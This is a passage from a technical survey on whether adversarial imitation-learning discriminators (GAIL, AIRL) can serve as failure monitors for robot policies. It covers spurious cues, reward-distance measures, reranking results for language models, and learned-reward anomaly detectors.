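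KlaskTron-IL also warns that the discriminator may have separated the expert from the GAIL policy by action size alone. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 m/s in each direction, but the GAIL policy could go up to 1.0 m/s and was at that limit on 99.65% of steps. If so, the distance to the ball would hardly affect the score.

The other figures don't quite fit this explanation. By the end of training, a rule that assigned every command above 0.2 m/s to the policy would have been right almost every time, but the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%. It evidently used action size less than it could have, perhaps because training froze it whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples exceeded 75%. Sweeping the command speed, as was done for distance, would help test the explanation.

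The benchmark's human recordings contain another possible cue. The researchers reconstructed the players' actions from changes in peg position, so the recorded velocities almost determine the actions. They removed velocity from the inputs when they trained policies by behavioral cloning on these recordings. A discriminator given both velocity and action could recognize a human demonstration by how closely the two agree, which is unrelated to playing well.

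### Five checks before reuse

The cheapest check is to score held-out demonstrations. The engineer should hold out whole demonstrations, because neighboring frames of one recording are nearly identical. Karras and colleagues give a convenient ratio, which uses average raw outputs (logits, for GAIL):

r = (training demonstrations − held-out demonstrations) / (training demonstrations − policy samples)

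A value of 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting. If the averages are 3.0 for the training demonstrations, 2.5 for the held-out ones and −2.0 for the policy, r is 0.1. If the held-out average is −1.5, r is 0.9, and the discriminator scores new expert behavior almost as low as the policy's, so the engineer should not reuse it as a monitor. The ratio becomes unstable when the training demonstrations and policy samples score almost the same, as they often do late in training, so the engineer should also look at the three averages. Recording some of the held-out demonstrations on another day, or with another operator, may also expose cues that the original demonstrations share.

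Next, the engineer should change features that don't matter and score the same behavior again. For the arm, the engineer could switch the lamp, recolor the gripper or move an unused object. In simulation, replaying the same commands keeps the movement the same. On a real arm, it may be easier to edit the recorded images. If switching the lamp alone moves the scores of acceptable episodes across the alarm threshold, or changes the score as much as dropping the block does, the discriminator isn't fit for any workplace where the lighting varies.

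An engineer can run a quick version of this test on an existing discriminator by scoring early frames, like those used in TRAIL. Before the arm has moved, the operator's frames and the policy's should get similar scores. A clear gap can't come from how well either performs the task, though it may come from a difference in starting conditions that the engineer already knows about.

The third check is to sweep features that do matter, as in the KlaskTron-IL probe. The engineer could vary the height at which the arm releases the block, starting from several recorded moments. The score should fall as the release gets high enough to chip the block. The engineer then has to compare the decrease with the ordinary variation in score among good placements. If the score rises with the damage, or the decrease is no larger than that variation, the monitor can't detect this failure. The sweep should include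 only combinations of features that can occur together, since moving the block without the gripper that holds it produces a state in neither data set.

If a feature still looks suspicious, the engineer can retrain the discriminator without it, using the stored demonstrations and negatives. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators without action inputs did almost as well overall, and better with human demonstrations. They suspect that the varying lengths of the human recordings forced the policy to move at a different speed from the demonstrator. Zhu and Wang's first discriminator, which used states and actions, reached an accuracy of 0.998 within a few training steps, possibly by relying on the actions. A later version, which used only eight joint positions and had other changes, reached about 0.78.

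The retrained discriminator can be less accurate and still work as a monitor, as long as it still ranks labeled successes above failures. Training a discriminator on the suspicious feature alone is also useful. If lamp brightness alone gives nearly the accuracy of the full discriminator, the original score probably depends on the lamp, and the engineer shouldn't reuse it without further evidence.

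However, removing inputs can also remove information the discriminator needs. Zhu and Wang note that the joint positions they use omit the object's position and its relation to the gripper. A discriminator given only joint positions could give the same score to an arm that is holding the block and one that has just missed it.

Comparing discriminators trained from different random seeds is useful for labeled episodes as well as for behavior in neither data set. *KlaskTron-IL* includes only one trained GAIL policy, so its probe can't show whether another run would produce the same curve. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* gives some reason to doubt that it would. Its experiments paused a policy's training at various points and kept training the discriminator. The scores for the unchanging policy's movements varied widely, and their range depended heavily on when the pause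 came.

If discriminators trained with different seeds flag different episodes as failures, the engineer shouldn't use any one of them as a monitor. Averaging their scores may help when the differences are random, but it won't remove a cue that all of them learned, so a failed lamp test is still a problem even when the scores agree across seeds.

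## Testing whether higher scores mean better behavior

A discriminator can respond to the right features and still score a clumsy success below a smooth failure. An engineer can test directly whether scores track quality by running the discriminator on episodes with known outcomes and checking whether the better ones score higher.

### A test with known outcomes

For the arm, the saved episodes from the early, middle and late policies cover most of the range from hopeless to expert. To distinguish good behavior from typical behavior, the set should also include good placements made by unusual routes and placements where the operator's usual high release chipped the block. Whoever labels the outcomes shouldn't see the scores.

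The engineer should then compute the AUC over all the episodes together and again within each policy's episodes. Suppose the early policy succeeds in 10 of 100 episodes and the late policy in 90 of 100. A score that puts every late episode above every early one but orders each policy's own episodes at random would have an AUC of 0.90 over all 200 episodes but 0.5 within each policy. A monitor watches one policy at a time, so this score would be useless as an alarm. A score may also rank each policy's episodes well but shift up or down from one policy to the next, so that a threshold chosen for one policy doesn't suit its replacement.

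The same test should include baselines that take little compute, such as elapsed time, the probability the policy assigned to its own actions, and distance to the nearest demonstration. If that distance ranks episodes as well as the discriminator does, the discriminator probably adds nothing beyond a typicality check.

### AIRL rewards compared with the true reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy it produces. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) reports that policies trained with AIRL came close to the expert at Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, but stayed far below the expert at the racing game Enduro. Neither result shows whether the learned reward ranks good play above bad.

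Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compared rewards directly, using a distance they call EPIC. The first step removes potential-based shaping from a reward R:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M is the average when the starting state is random too. Shaping changes R and these averages by amounts that cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

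Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards on PointMaze, a small simulated task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives the distances computed on transitions from a policy that acts at random, the correlations those distances imply, and the true return of a new policy trained on each reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Implied correlation | Return of new policy |
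|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 1.00 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.07 | 0.99 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.35 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −0.20 | −30.7 |

The AIRL rewards were roughly ten times as far from the true reward as the other learned rewards. Leftover shaping can't explain this, because EPIC removes it. Yet the policies AIRL trained alongside these rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the transitions those policies make but not for the different ones a new policy makes. This fits the low reward consistency Luo and colleagues later measured.

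Gleave and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the correlation between total learned reward and total true reward per episode, which is closer to what a monitor needs. For the state-only AIRL reward, their distances imply correlations of about 0.40 on random episodes, 0.45 on expert episodes and 0.88 on episodes that mix random and expert behavior. The wider range of outcomes in the mixed episodes probably explains much of the difference. For the reward that also used the action, the correlation on mixed episodes was −0.86, so its totals tended to be higher when the true totals were lower. Shaping can distort these figures when episodes start in different places, but it would also distort an alarm that adds up rewards.

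The choice of test episodes can hide a serious fault in a reward. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 on random behavior and almost zero on expert behavior, because neither the random nor the expert policy went near that spot often. On a mixture of behavior, the distance was 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, about as bad as the AIRL results.

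EPIC can mislead because its averages include transitions between arbitrary pairs of states. Many of these transitions are physically impossible, and a learned reward can have any value on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a reward that is correct, apart from shaping, on possible transitions and random on impossible ones. In a navigation task, EPIC gave a distance of 0.64 between this reward and the true one, although a policy trained on this reward did well. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to possible transitions, and it gave a distance of 0.

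Wulfe and colleagues didn't test AIRL rewards, so some of AIRL's large EPIC distance may come from impossible transitions. But the retrained policies and the episode totals involve only possible transitions, and AIRL also does badly on both. DARD might not resolve this in PointMaze, because it is sensitive to noise where neighboring transitions have nearly equal rewards. Wulfe and colleagues had this problem in a point maze.

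*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses a related difficulty, which is that most samples cover few of the transitions EPIC needs. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's measure, SRRD, adds further averages to handle such samples. Any of these distances can measure quality only by comparison with a trustworthy reward. An engineer may have one in simulation but rarely has one for a real arm, and labeled episodes are easier to get.

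### Where the quality signal comes from

The best results for reused discriminators come from systems that choose between candidates. In two of these systems, the training labels already contain information about outcomes.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to solve mathematics and coding problems in steps, then uses its discriminator to choose between solutions. The discriminator's positive examples are the model's own solutions that reached a correct final answer, which a program can check. The negative examples are the model's current solutions, both right and wrong.

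This changes what the score means. Suppose that the model isn't changing much and that both sets contain each question equally often. The positives are then the negatives with the wrong solutions taken out, and Bayes' rule gives the ideal density ratio for a partial solution:

ratio = P(correct answer | question and steps so far) / P(correct answer | question)

If the model solves a question 25% of the time, a good first step that raises its chance to 50% gives a ratio of 2 and a logit of 0.69. A mistake that cuts the chance to 5% gives a ratio of 0.2 and a logit of −1.61. The ideal logit therefore measures progress towards a correct answer, which is a form of quality. The real data fit this only roughly, because the positives also include solutions from earlier in training.

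At test time, AIRL-S computes the logit, f − log π, at each step and uses the lowest value as the solution's score. This logit can stay informative for as long as the model makes mistakes, because the positive examples contain none of the model's wrong answers, whereas the logit in ordinary AIRL shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the expert. But scoring another model's solutions requires choosing which policy's probabilities to use for π.

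*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't use an answer checker. Its method, R-AIRL, treats a model's solution as positive if the final answer matches the demonstration's and negative otherwise. It also adds corrupted demonstrations to the negatives, for example with a changed number or a flipped sign. If the demonstrations are correct, matching answers are correct too, so the rule effectively supplies outcome labels. At test time, R-AIRL averages the logit over the solution's tokens (words or parts of words), with more weight on later ones. The discriminator has no separate policy term, so this is a GAIL-style logit despite the method's name.

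An experiment with a small model on grade-school mathematics shows how much the labels matter. The version without the matching rule is the closest to an ordinary leftover discriminator, and its reward separated right from wrong solutions not much better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.62. Adding the rule raised the AUC to 0.77, and the full set of corruptions raised it to 0.85. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 and then 0.54. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each version also trained its own policy. The policy trained without the rule solved 31% of the problems, while the others typically solved 56%.

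The third system trains its discriminator without outcome labels. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) simulates traffic for testing Waymo's self-driving cars. Its discriminator learns to distinguish recorded from simulated traffic using only the state. The simulator runs 16 versions of a scene in parallel, and every two seconds it drops the half scored as least realistic and copies the rest. The score uses D itself, which in this paper is high for simulated behavior. It takes the highest D for each car and sums these values over the cars, so a higher total means a less realistic version.

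The discriminator can also reflect driving quality in two other ways. First, crashes are rare in the recordings, so a crash is a strong sign that a scene is simulated. The collision detector went off in 0.99% of the recorded scenes, partly because of measurement errors. Second, Igl and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 training steps and kept the one with the lowest sum of collision rate and off-road time on 200 validation scenes. They therefore used collision data to help choose the discriminator, although they never trained it on that data.

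### How much the scores help

Symphony's pruning had the largest effect. With a policy trained by behavioral cloning, it cut the share of scenes with a collision from 16.65% to 1.84% and the share of time spent off the road from 2.16% to 0.35%. On Waymo's public data, the collision rate fell from 24.65% to 4.94%. Some of the improvement came from training rather than selection at test time, because the policy had also trained on scenes that the pruning kept. For a policy that had already trained against a discriminator, the collision rate fell less, from 5.34% to 2.97%.

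The pruning also made the traffic less varied. Igl and colleagues measured how far the mix of turns diverged from the recorded mix, and with the cloned policy this divergence rose from 0.0028 to 0.0053. Right turns became too rare. They largely fixed this by giving each car a route before the simulation began, which reduced the divergence to 0.0012 and left collisions at 1.80%. Right turns are good driving, so if the discriminator gives simulated right turns worse scores, a monitor that uses it may raise more false alarms on them.

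The search can also act after a collision. If two simulated cars collide one second into a two-second window, the simulator can discard that version of the scene when the window ends. A monitor on a real car has to raise the alarm before the crash, and the fall in collisions doesn't show that the discriminator could do that.

On reasoning tasks, Jin and colleagues compared their discriminator, AIRL-S, with other models that score solutions step by step. Each chose among 64 solutions per problem from each of four language models, on three mathematics benchmarks. On average, AIRL-S beat Math-Shepherd, which was trained on step labels, by 2.4 percentage points. It beat EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from training on final outcomes, by 1.4 points. These scoring models started from different language models, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

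A second comparison gave every system the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AIRL-S averaged 61.3% after reranking, against 57.6% for the best rival, which had trained on step labels. But their policies had scored 55.3% and 50.7% before reranking. Choosing between solutions therefore added 6.0 points for AIRL-S and 6.9 for the rival, so the better policy accounts for AIRL-S's lead here. (The rival also had more room to improve.)

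Some of the other leads are small. With a weaker language model, Jin and colleagues report that AIRL-S scored 24.1% on 83 competition questions and the best alternative scored 23.0%, a difference of about one question. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, AIRL-S tied with two rivals at 3.3%. The evidence supports the claim that a discriminator can choose about as well as models trained on step labels, provided someone can check the final answers used to select its positive examples.

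R-AIRL's tests cover 27 combinations of language model, data set and reward type. Each test compares using the reward to pick one of 16 solutions with picking one of the same 16 at random. Using the reward raised accuracy in 26 combinations, by 0.1 to 17.4 points, and lowered it by 1.0 point in one, on a broad set of exam questions. The median change was 2.5 points. Many of the smaller gains are within the margin of error.

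The 17.4-point gain came from a model whose adversarial training had gone badly. Reranking raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 38.4% to 55.7%, still below the 70.1% that ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model reached without reranking. The discriminator had evidently kept useful information that the policy had not learned.

The paper also compares the reward with simpler ways of choosing. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for that fine-tuned model with the reward that scores only the end of a solution.

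| Solutions to choose from | Highest probability under the model | Most common answer | Highest reward | Vote weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +10.9 | +9.9 | +12.3 |
| 16 | +0.8 | +15.6 | +11.3 | +16.4 |

With 16 solutions, a majority vote beat the reward alone in 13 of 18 comparisons across models and data sets. Weighting the votes by reward changed the vote's accuracy by −0.3 to +2.2 points. An arm that gets one attempt can't take a vote, so the row with two solutions is the most relevant to a monitor. In that row, the reward clearly adds information that the model's own probabilities lack.

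R-AIRL's reward can also help locate an error. The researchers changed one number or sign in otherwise correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. This is encouraging for a monitor that must flag errors as they occur. However, the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of corruption, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate.

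### Why choosing is easier than raising an alarm

All three systems compare candidates for the same task, whereas an alarm usually compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the arm must pick up a block from the open table in one task and from against a wall in another. In the open, a good grasp has a logit of 3 and a bad one has a logit of 1. Against the wall, a good grasp has a logit of 0 and a bad one has a logit of −2. Picking the higher-scoring grasp gives the good one in both tasks. But no single threshold separates good grasps from bad ones, because the bad grasp in the open scores higher than the good one against the wall. The AUC over both tasks is only 0.75.

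Shifts like this can arise even with an ideal discriminator. Under the formula for AIRL-S, a correct solution to a question that the model solves 90% of the time has a final logit of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. On a question that it solves 10% of the time, a partial solution with a 20% chance of success has a logit of ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. The partial solution scores higher even though it will probably fail, because the logit accurately measures progress on each question but from different starting points. The free constant c(x) in Ma and colleagues' theorem has the same effect on scores for different prompts.

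These shifts cancel when a system picks the highest score for one question, but they don't always cancel when it adds scores up. AIRL-S normally adds the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. For example, if three solutions give answer A with a score of 1 each and one gives answer B with a score of 2, A wins by 3 to 2. If every score for that question were 1.5 lower, the totals would be −1.5 and 0.5, and B would win. This way of voting therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero, as an alarm does.

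Reranking also doesn't test for the errors that matter most in an alarm, because its results depend only on questions with a mixture of right and wrong solutions. If all 16 solutions are correct, reranking can't choose badly, but an alarm could go off on every one of them. If all 16 are wrong, reranking does no better or worse than a random choice, but a monitor would have to recognize that none of them is acceptable.

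For the same language model on the same exam questions, two of R-AIRL's reward types were about equally good at separating correct from incorrect answers, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.71, but their expected calibration errors were 10% and 40%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of being correct and the actual share of correct answers. An engineer can correct a consistent error by setting the threshold on labeled examples, but a single correction can't remove shifts that differ from task to task.

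To find out whether a score has this problem, the engineer can compare the AUC within each task with the AUC over all tasks together. If the AUC is 0.9 within tasks but 0.6 over all of them, the score could still help the arm choose between several planned grasps. To use the score for an alarm, the engineer would need a separate threshold for each task, or a reference score to subtract, such as the average over several simulated attempts from the same starting position.

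## Testing whether low scores mean unusual or unsafe behavior

Even with a suitable threshold for each task, an engineer still has to know what an alarm means. A low score could mean that the behavior is rare in the demonstrations, that the training policy did it more often than the operator did, or that it is harmful. Any one of these can be true without the other two, as made-up figures for the arm show.

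| Behavior | Share of operator's pairs | Share of policy's pairs | Ideal D | Rare in demonstrations? | More common under the policy? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grasp from above | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | Yes | No | No |
| Gentle grasp from the left | 20% | 40% | 0.33 | No | Yes | No |
| Release from too high | 20% | 10% | 0.67 | No | No | Yes |

The gentle grasp is common and harmless, but it is the only behavior that scores below 0.5, because it is the only one the policy does more often than the operator does. A low score therefore indicates harm only if the policy does harmful things more often than the operator does.

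### Labeling novelty and harm separately

To find out what the alarms respond to, the engineer can label each test episode by whether it looks unlike the demonstrations and whether it ends in harm. Suppose that of 200 episodes, 40 are unusual and harmful, 10 look normal but are harmful, 30 are unusual but harmless, and 120 are normal and harmless. A detector that responds only to novelty flags the 70 unusual episodes. It catches 40 of the 50 harmful episodes, a detection rate of 80%, and flags 30 of the 150 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 20%.

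Those two rates depend heavily on the mix of episodes. If only 3 of the 150 successes had been unusual, the same detector would have had a false alarm rate of 2% and looked like a good failure detector. The engineer should report the share of episodes that trigger an alarm in each of the four groups. For this detector, that share is 100% in both unusual groups and 0% among the failures that look normal.

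The engineer can also search the demonstrations and the stored policy rollouts for close matches to each flagged movement. If both contain many matches but the rollouts contain more, the movement probably triggered the alarm because the policy makes it more often than the demonstrators did.

### Learned rewards as anomaly detectors

Most experiments that use learned rewards to detect anomalies test only for unusual behavior. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) learns a reward from a person's recorded trips and flags new trips that score low on it. The training resembles GAIL's. It raises the reward of recorded trips and lowers the reward of trips that a policy generates, including those from earlier in training.

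The reward network has ten outputs, each trained on a different random sample of the data. To compute the normality score, the method averages the outputs, subtracts the mean reward over all observations, and divides by the standard deviation. Scores below −2 count as anomalies. A second version raises an alarm only if the ten outputs also roughly agree.

Oh and Iyengar's model sets the probability of a person's trip τ to exp(R(τ)) / Z, where R is the trip's total reward and Z is a constant. The total reward is then ln p(τ) + ln Z, so it is by construction a typicality score that ranks trips by how probable they are for that person. Oh and Iyengar, however, present the reward as a way to understand the person's motives.

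The test anomalies fit that reading, because a trip could count as anomalous without being unsafe. For each of ten people in a GPS data set, the anomalies were other people's trips and some of the person's own that the researchers had labeled by hand, such as one with an odd detour. For 442 taxi drivers in Porto, the anomalies were trips of more than 50 minutes, cropped so that their length wouldn't reveal them as anomalies.

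When anomalies made up 10% of the test set of the ten people's trips, the second version detected 84% of them, but only 35% of its alarms were correct. When anomalies made up 5%, only 18% were correct. These figures imply that the detector flagged about the same share of ordinary trips in both tests, a little under a fifth. Real failures may be rarer still, in which case nearly all the alarms would be false.

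*OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) uses behavioral cloning instead. Its detector estimates how much worse each action is than the best available one, and checks whether the estimated value of the state rises steadily over the trip. The anomalies include artificial detours by taxis and ships, random disturbances, and a weak agent in LunarLander, a simple rocket-landing game. The weak agent's average return was 57, compared with 281 for the normal agent. The LunarLander case comes closer to a test of quality, but the weak agent also flew differently, so a detector that measured only novelty could have done well too.

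Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing for danger. They simulated more than 14,000 drives and used rules to label anomalies such as zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, straddling lanes and tailgating. Some of these are dangerous, but the threshold for a sharp turn, a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², comes from research on passenger comfort.

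The TRAP method trains a classifier on states, actions and a learned reward to predict whether a drive will end in a crash or off the road. The researchers produced these failures by varying the traffic and adding noise to an expert driving policy. The classifier is also trained on shortened versions of the drives, which should help it predict failures early. The training labels contain information about outcomes, as they do in the best results for reused discriminators.

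The next table compares F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, so a detector scores well only if both are high. The competing methods include one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around normal data, and autoencoders, which flag data they reconstruct badly.

| Work | Anomalies in the test | Best F1 of the method | Best F1 of a rival |
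|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Iyengar | Other people's trips and odd detours | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Oh and Iyengar | Long taxi trips | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | Weak LunarLander agent | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues | Taxi detours | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ship detours | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Bastola and colleagues | Driving that breaks the rules above | 0.82 | 0.69 |

TRAP's lead over its closest rival, Isolation Forest, is less secure than it looks. Isolation Forest flags points that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. When Bastola and colleagues set many of the simulated laser sensor readings to zero, its F1 rose to 0.87 and TRAP's rose to 0.88. It is odd that losing readings improved detection, and the researchers suggest that noise can increase the contrast between normal and anomalous drives. TRAP also differs from its rivals in several ways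 at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the learned reward contributes.

They also rebuilt Oh and Iyengar's detector and ran it on the same drives. It classified only 26.9% of them correctly, with an F1 of 0.41, so reversing every decision would have given an accuracy of 73.1%. The expert drives used for training contained anomalies, so the learned reward may have scored such driving as normal. A mistake in the rebuilt version could also explain the result. Either way, a detector that works on commuters' trips may not work on dangerous driving.

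### Steering commands that led to a crash

*Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor built directly from a discriminator. The discriminator takes a camera image and a steering command and outputs an "energy". It is trained to output low energy for the human driver's commands and high energy for a generator's. Only the discriminator is used after training.

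For each image, the monitor computes the energy of many evenly spaced steering commands and picks the command with the lowest energy. It raises an alarm if the issued command is too far from that one, regardless of the issued command's own energy. Adding a constant to every energy for an image wouldn't change the result, so this design isn't affected by the shifts in energy between scenes that make a fixed threshold unreliable.

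A person overrode the controller of a small indoor vehicle to create anomalies. In one case the vehicle went straight where it should have turned right, and in the other it turned left too early. It crashed into a wall both times, so this tested unsafe behavior. In the examples shown, the distance from the lowest-energy command was small during normal driving and grew before the crashes.

However, Patel and colleagues give only example plots, with no error rates and no comparison with other methods. A network that predicts the driver's steering might do as well. They also did not test safe but unusual commands. For example, if the vehicle could pass an obstacle on either side, the command with the lowest energy would steer to one side, and the monitor might go off when the controller chose the other.

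### Why a perfect density doesn't settle what is typical

An engineer who only wants to detect unusual behavior might skip the discriminator and estimate how densely the demonstrations cover each behavior. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a failure of this approach. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data, even though it never generated anything that looked like a house number.

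They suspect that the densest points are not the typical ones. Suppose a recording of the arm consists of 100 measurements, each following an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every measurement equals its average. But deviations across the 100 measurements add up, so almost all recordings lie about √100, or 10, standard deviations from that point. The density there is e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical recording, yet the chance that a recording falls within 5 standard deviations of it is less than one in a trillion. If all the sensors got stuck at their average readings, a density monitor would give the arm its best possible score.

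Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose flagging data whose log density is far above or below the average log density. This catches the stuck sensors, and it solved several of the difficult image cases. But it misses any anomaly with the usual density. For example, a recording with one measurement 10 standard deviations off and the other 99 exactly average passes because it is about the same distance from the center as a typical recording.

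Researchers still disagree about why the image models fail. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether the cause is typicality or badly estimated densities. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that a region can have a very high density but contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved.

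Better estimates would solve only part of the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the way a density ranks points depends on the choice of coordinates, even when the density is known exactly. Suppose one engineer records the speed of the gripper and another records its square, which is proportional to kinetic energy. Both recordings contain the same information, but squaring stretches the scale by a factor of twice the speed, which divides the density by the same factor.

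| Gripper speed | Operator's density, by speed | Operator's density, by squared speed | Policy's density, by speed | Policy's density, by squared speed | Operator-to-policy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 in both |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.5 in both |

The operator's density is higher at a speed of 4 than at a speed of 1 if it is calculated over speed, but lower if it is calculated over squared speed. The two engineers would therefore disagree about which movement is more unusual, even though neither has made a mistake. AIRL's f has the same weakness when actions are continuous. Changing the units shifts all its scores equally, but a change like squaring can reorder them.

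Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give points almost any densities. It can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same problem, because in coordinates that spread the data evenly, every point has the same density, so every point passes.

### What a density ratio fixes and what it doesn't

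In the table, the ratio stays the same because the change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. An ideal GAIL score therefore doesn't depend on whether the engineer records speed or its square. A real discriminator's scores can still differ between the two, because the choice of inputs affects which patterns a network learns easily from limited data.

The ratio doesn't solve the problem of the stuck sensors. Suppose the policy's 100 measurements have the same averages as the operator's but twice the standard deviation. The ideal logit is then 69.3 − 0.375r², where r is the distance from the average in the operator's standard deviations. The stuck sensors have a logit of 69. A usual operator recording, with r = 10, has a logit of 32, and so does the recording with a single measurement 10 standard deviations off. All three values are correct as log ratios, because the policy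 is even less likely than the operator to produce any of these recordings.

A ratio also needs a second distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that the real distribution of anomalies is hard to obtain, and lists substitutes from earlier research, including one based on data compression. In GAIL, the training policy supplies this second distribution, although nobody chose it to resemble future failures. Even an ideal ratio is undefined where neither data set has any samples.

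### Separating failures from harmless anomalies

Rolland and colleagues measured how much a detector's performance drops when it has to find failures and not just anomalies. They recorded ten household and industrial tasks, such as setting a table and sorting screws, and also recorded a learned policy soldering. Each recording has separate labels for anomalies and failures.

The first stage of the FIDeL system compares the current camera image with the most similar moment in the demonstrations. It flags the image if enough small patches differ by more than they did in held-out demonstrations. This stage's AUC for detecting anomalies was 0.71 on the ten tasks and 0.87 on soldering, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for the best alternative.

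When the researchers relabeled harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the first stage correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points on soldering, even though the detector's output had not changed.

The second stage, the image-and-text model, filters out harmless anomalies. It receives a description of the task, the matching image from the demonstrations, the current image and a map of the suspicious areas. With this stage, the system detected 85.8% of the failure images but also raised an alarm on 25.2% of the acceptable ones. These false alarms could interrupt the robot frequently unless it waits for several alarms in a row before stopping.

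A filter of this kind could also follow a GAIL discriminator, but it can only remove alarms. If the discriminator gives a harmful release a high score, the release never reaches the filter. Rolland and colleagues also report that their filter wrongly dismissed a few real failures. The system may also miss errors of order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because each image looks normal by itself.

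An engineer with a good simulator can define failure directly instead. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) does this for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The method computes which states would lead the aircraft, under its own controller, to an unsafe state within 8 seconds. Any image from one of those states counts as an anomaly, however common it is. The researchers repeated the calculation for three runways at two times of day and in two kinds of weather, because the controller can steer differently from the same position when the view changes.

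For the arm, the engineer could run a simulation from each recorded state and check whether the policy drops the block. A classifier trained on the results would learn to predict these failures, but only for the policy and conditions in the simulation.

### When the demonstrations are unsafe

Harmful behavior can also score as normal if the operator's demonstrations include it. With an alarm at D = 0.1, an ideal discriminator flags a behavior only if the training policy did it more than nine times as often as the operator. If 1% of the operator's pairs contain an unsafe behavior, the alarm misses it unless it appears in more than 9% of the policy's pairs.

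Oh and Iyengar argue that their method tolerates a small share of anomalies in the training data, but their experiments vary only the share in the test data. Bastola and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they removed some types of anomalous driving from the expert drives and retrained each detector.

| Types removed from the expert drives | F1, Isolation Forest | F1, one-class support vector machine | F1, TRAP |
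|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Two most common | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Three most common | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Two rarest | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Three rarest | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Removing the most common types helped all three detectors, especially the two that treat the expert drives only as examples of normal driving. But single comparisons are noisy. TRAP got worse when the two rarest types were missing, and another classifier went from 0.42 to 0.74 between the second and third rows. Removing drives also left less training data. Still, Isolation Forest improved enough to suggest that screening demonstrations is worth the effort.

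Under the ideal formula, even imperfect screening makes the monitor much more sensitive to unsafe pairs. If an engineer finds and removes nine in ten of the unsafe pairs in the operator's data, their share of that data falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the monitor raises an alarm once they exceed about 0.9% of the policy's pairs. Moving the removed pairs to the negative samples, instead of deleting them, lowers their score further.

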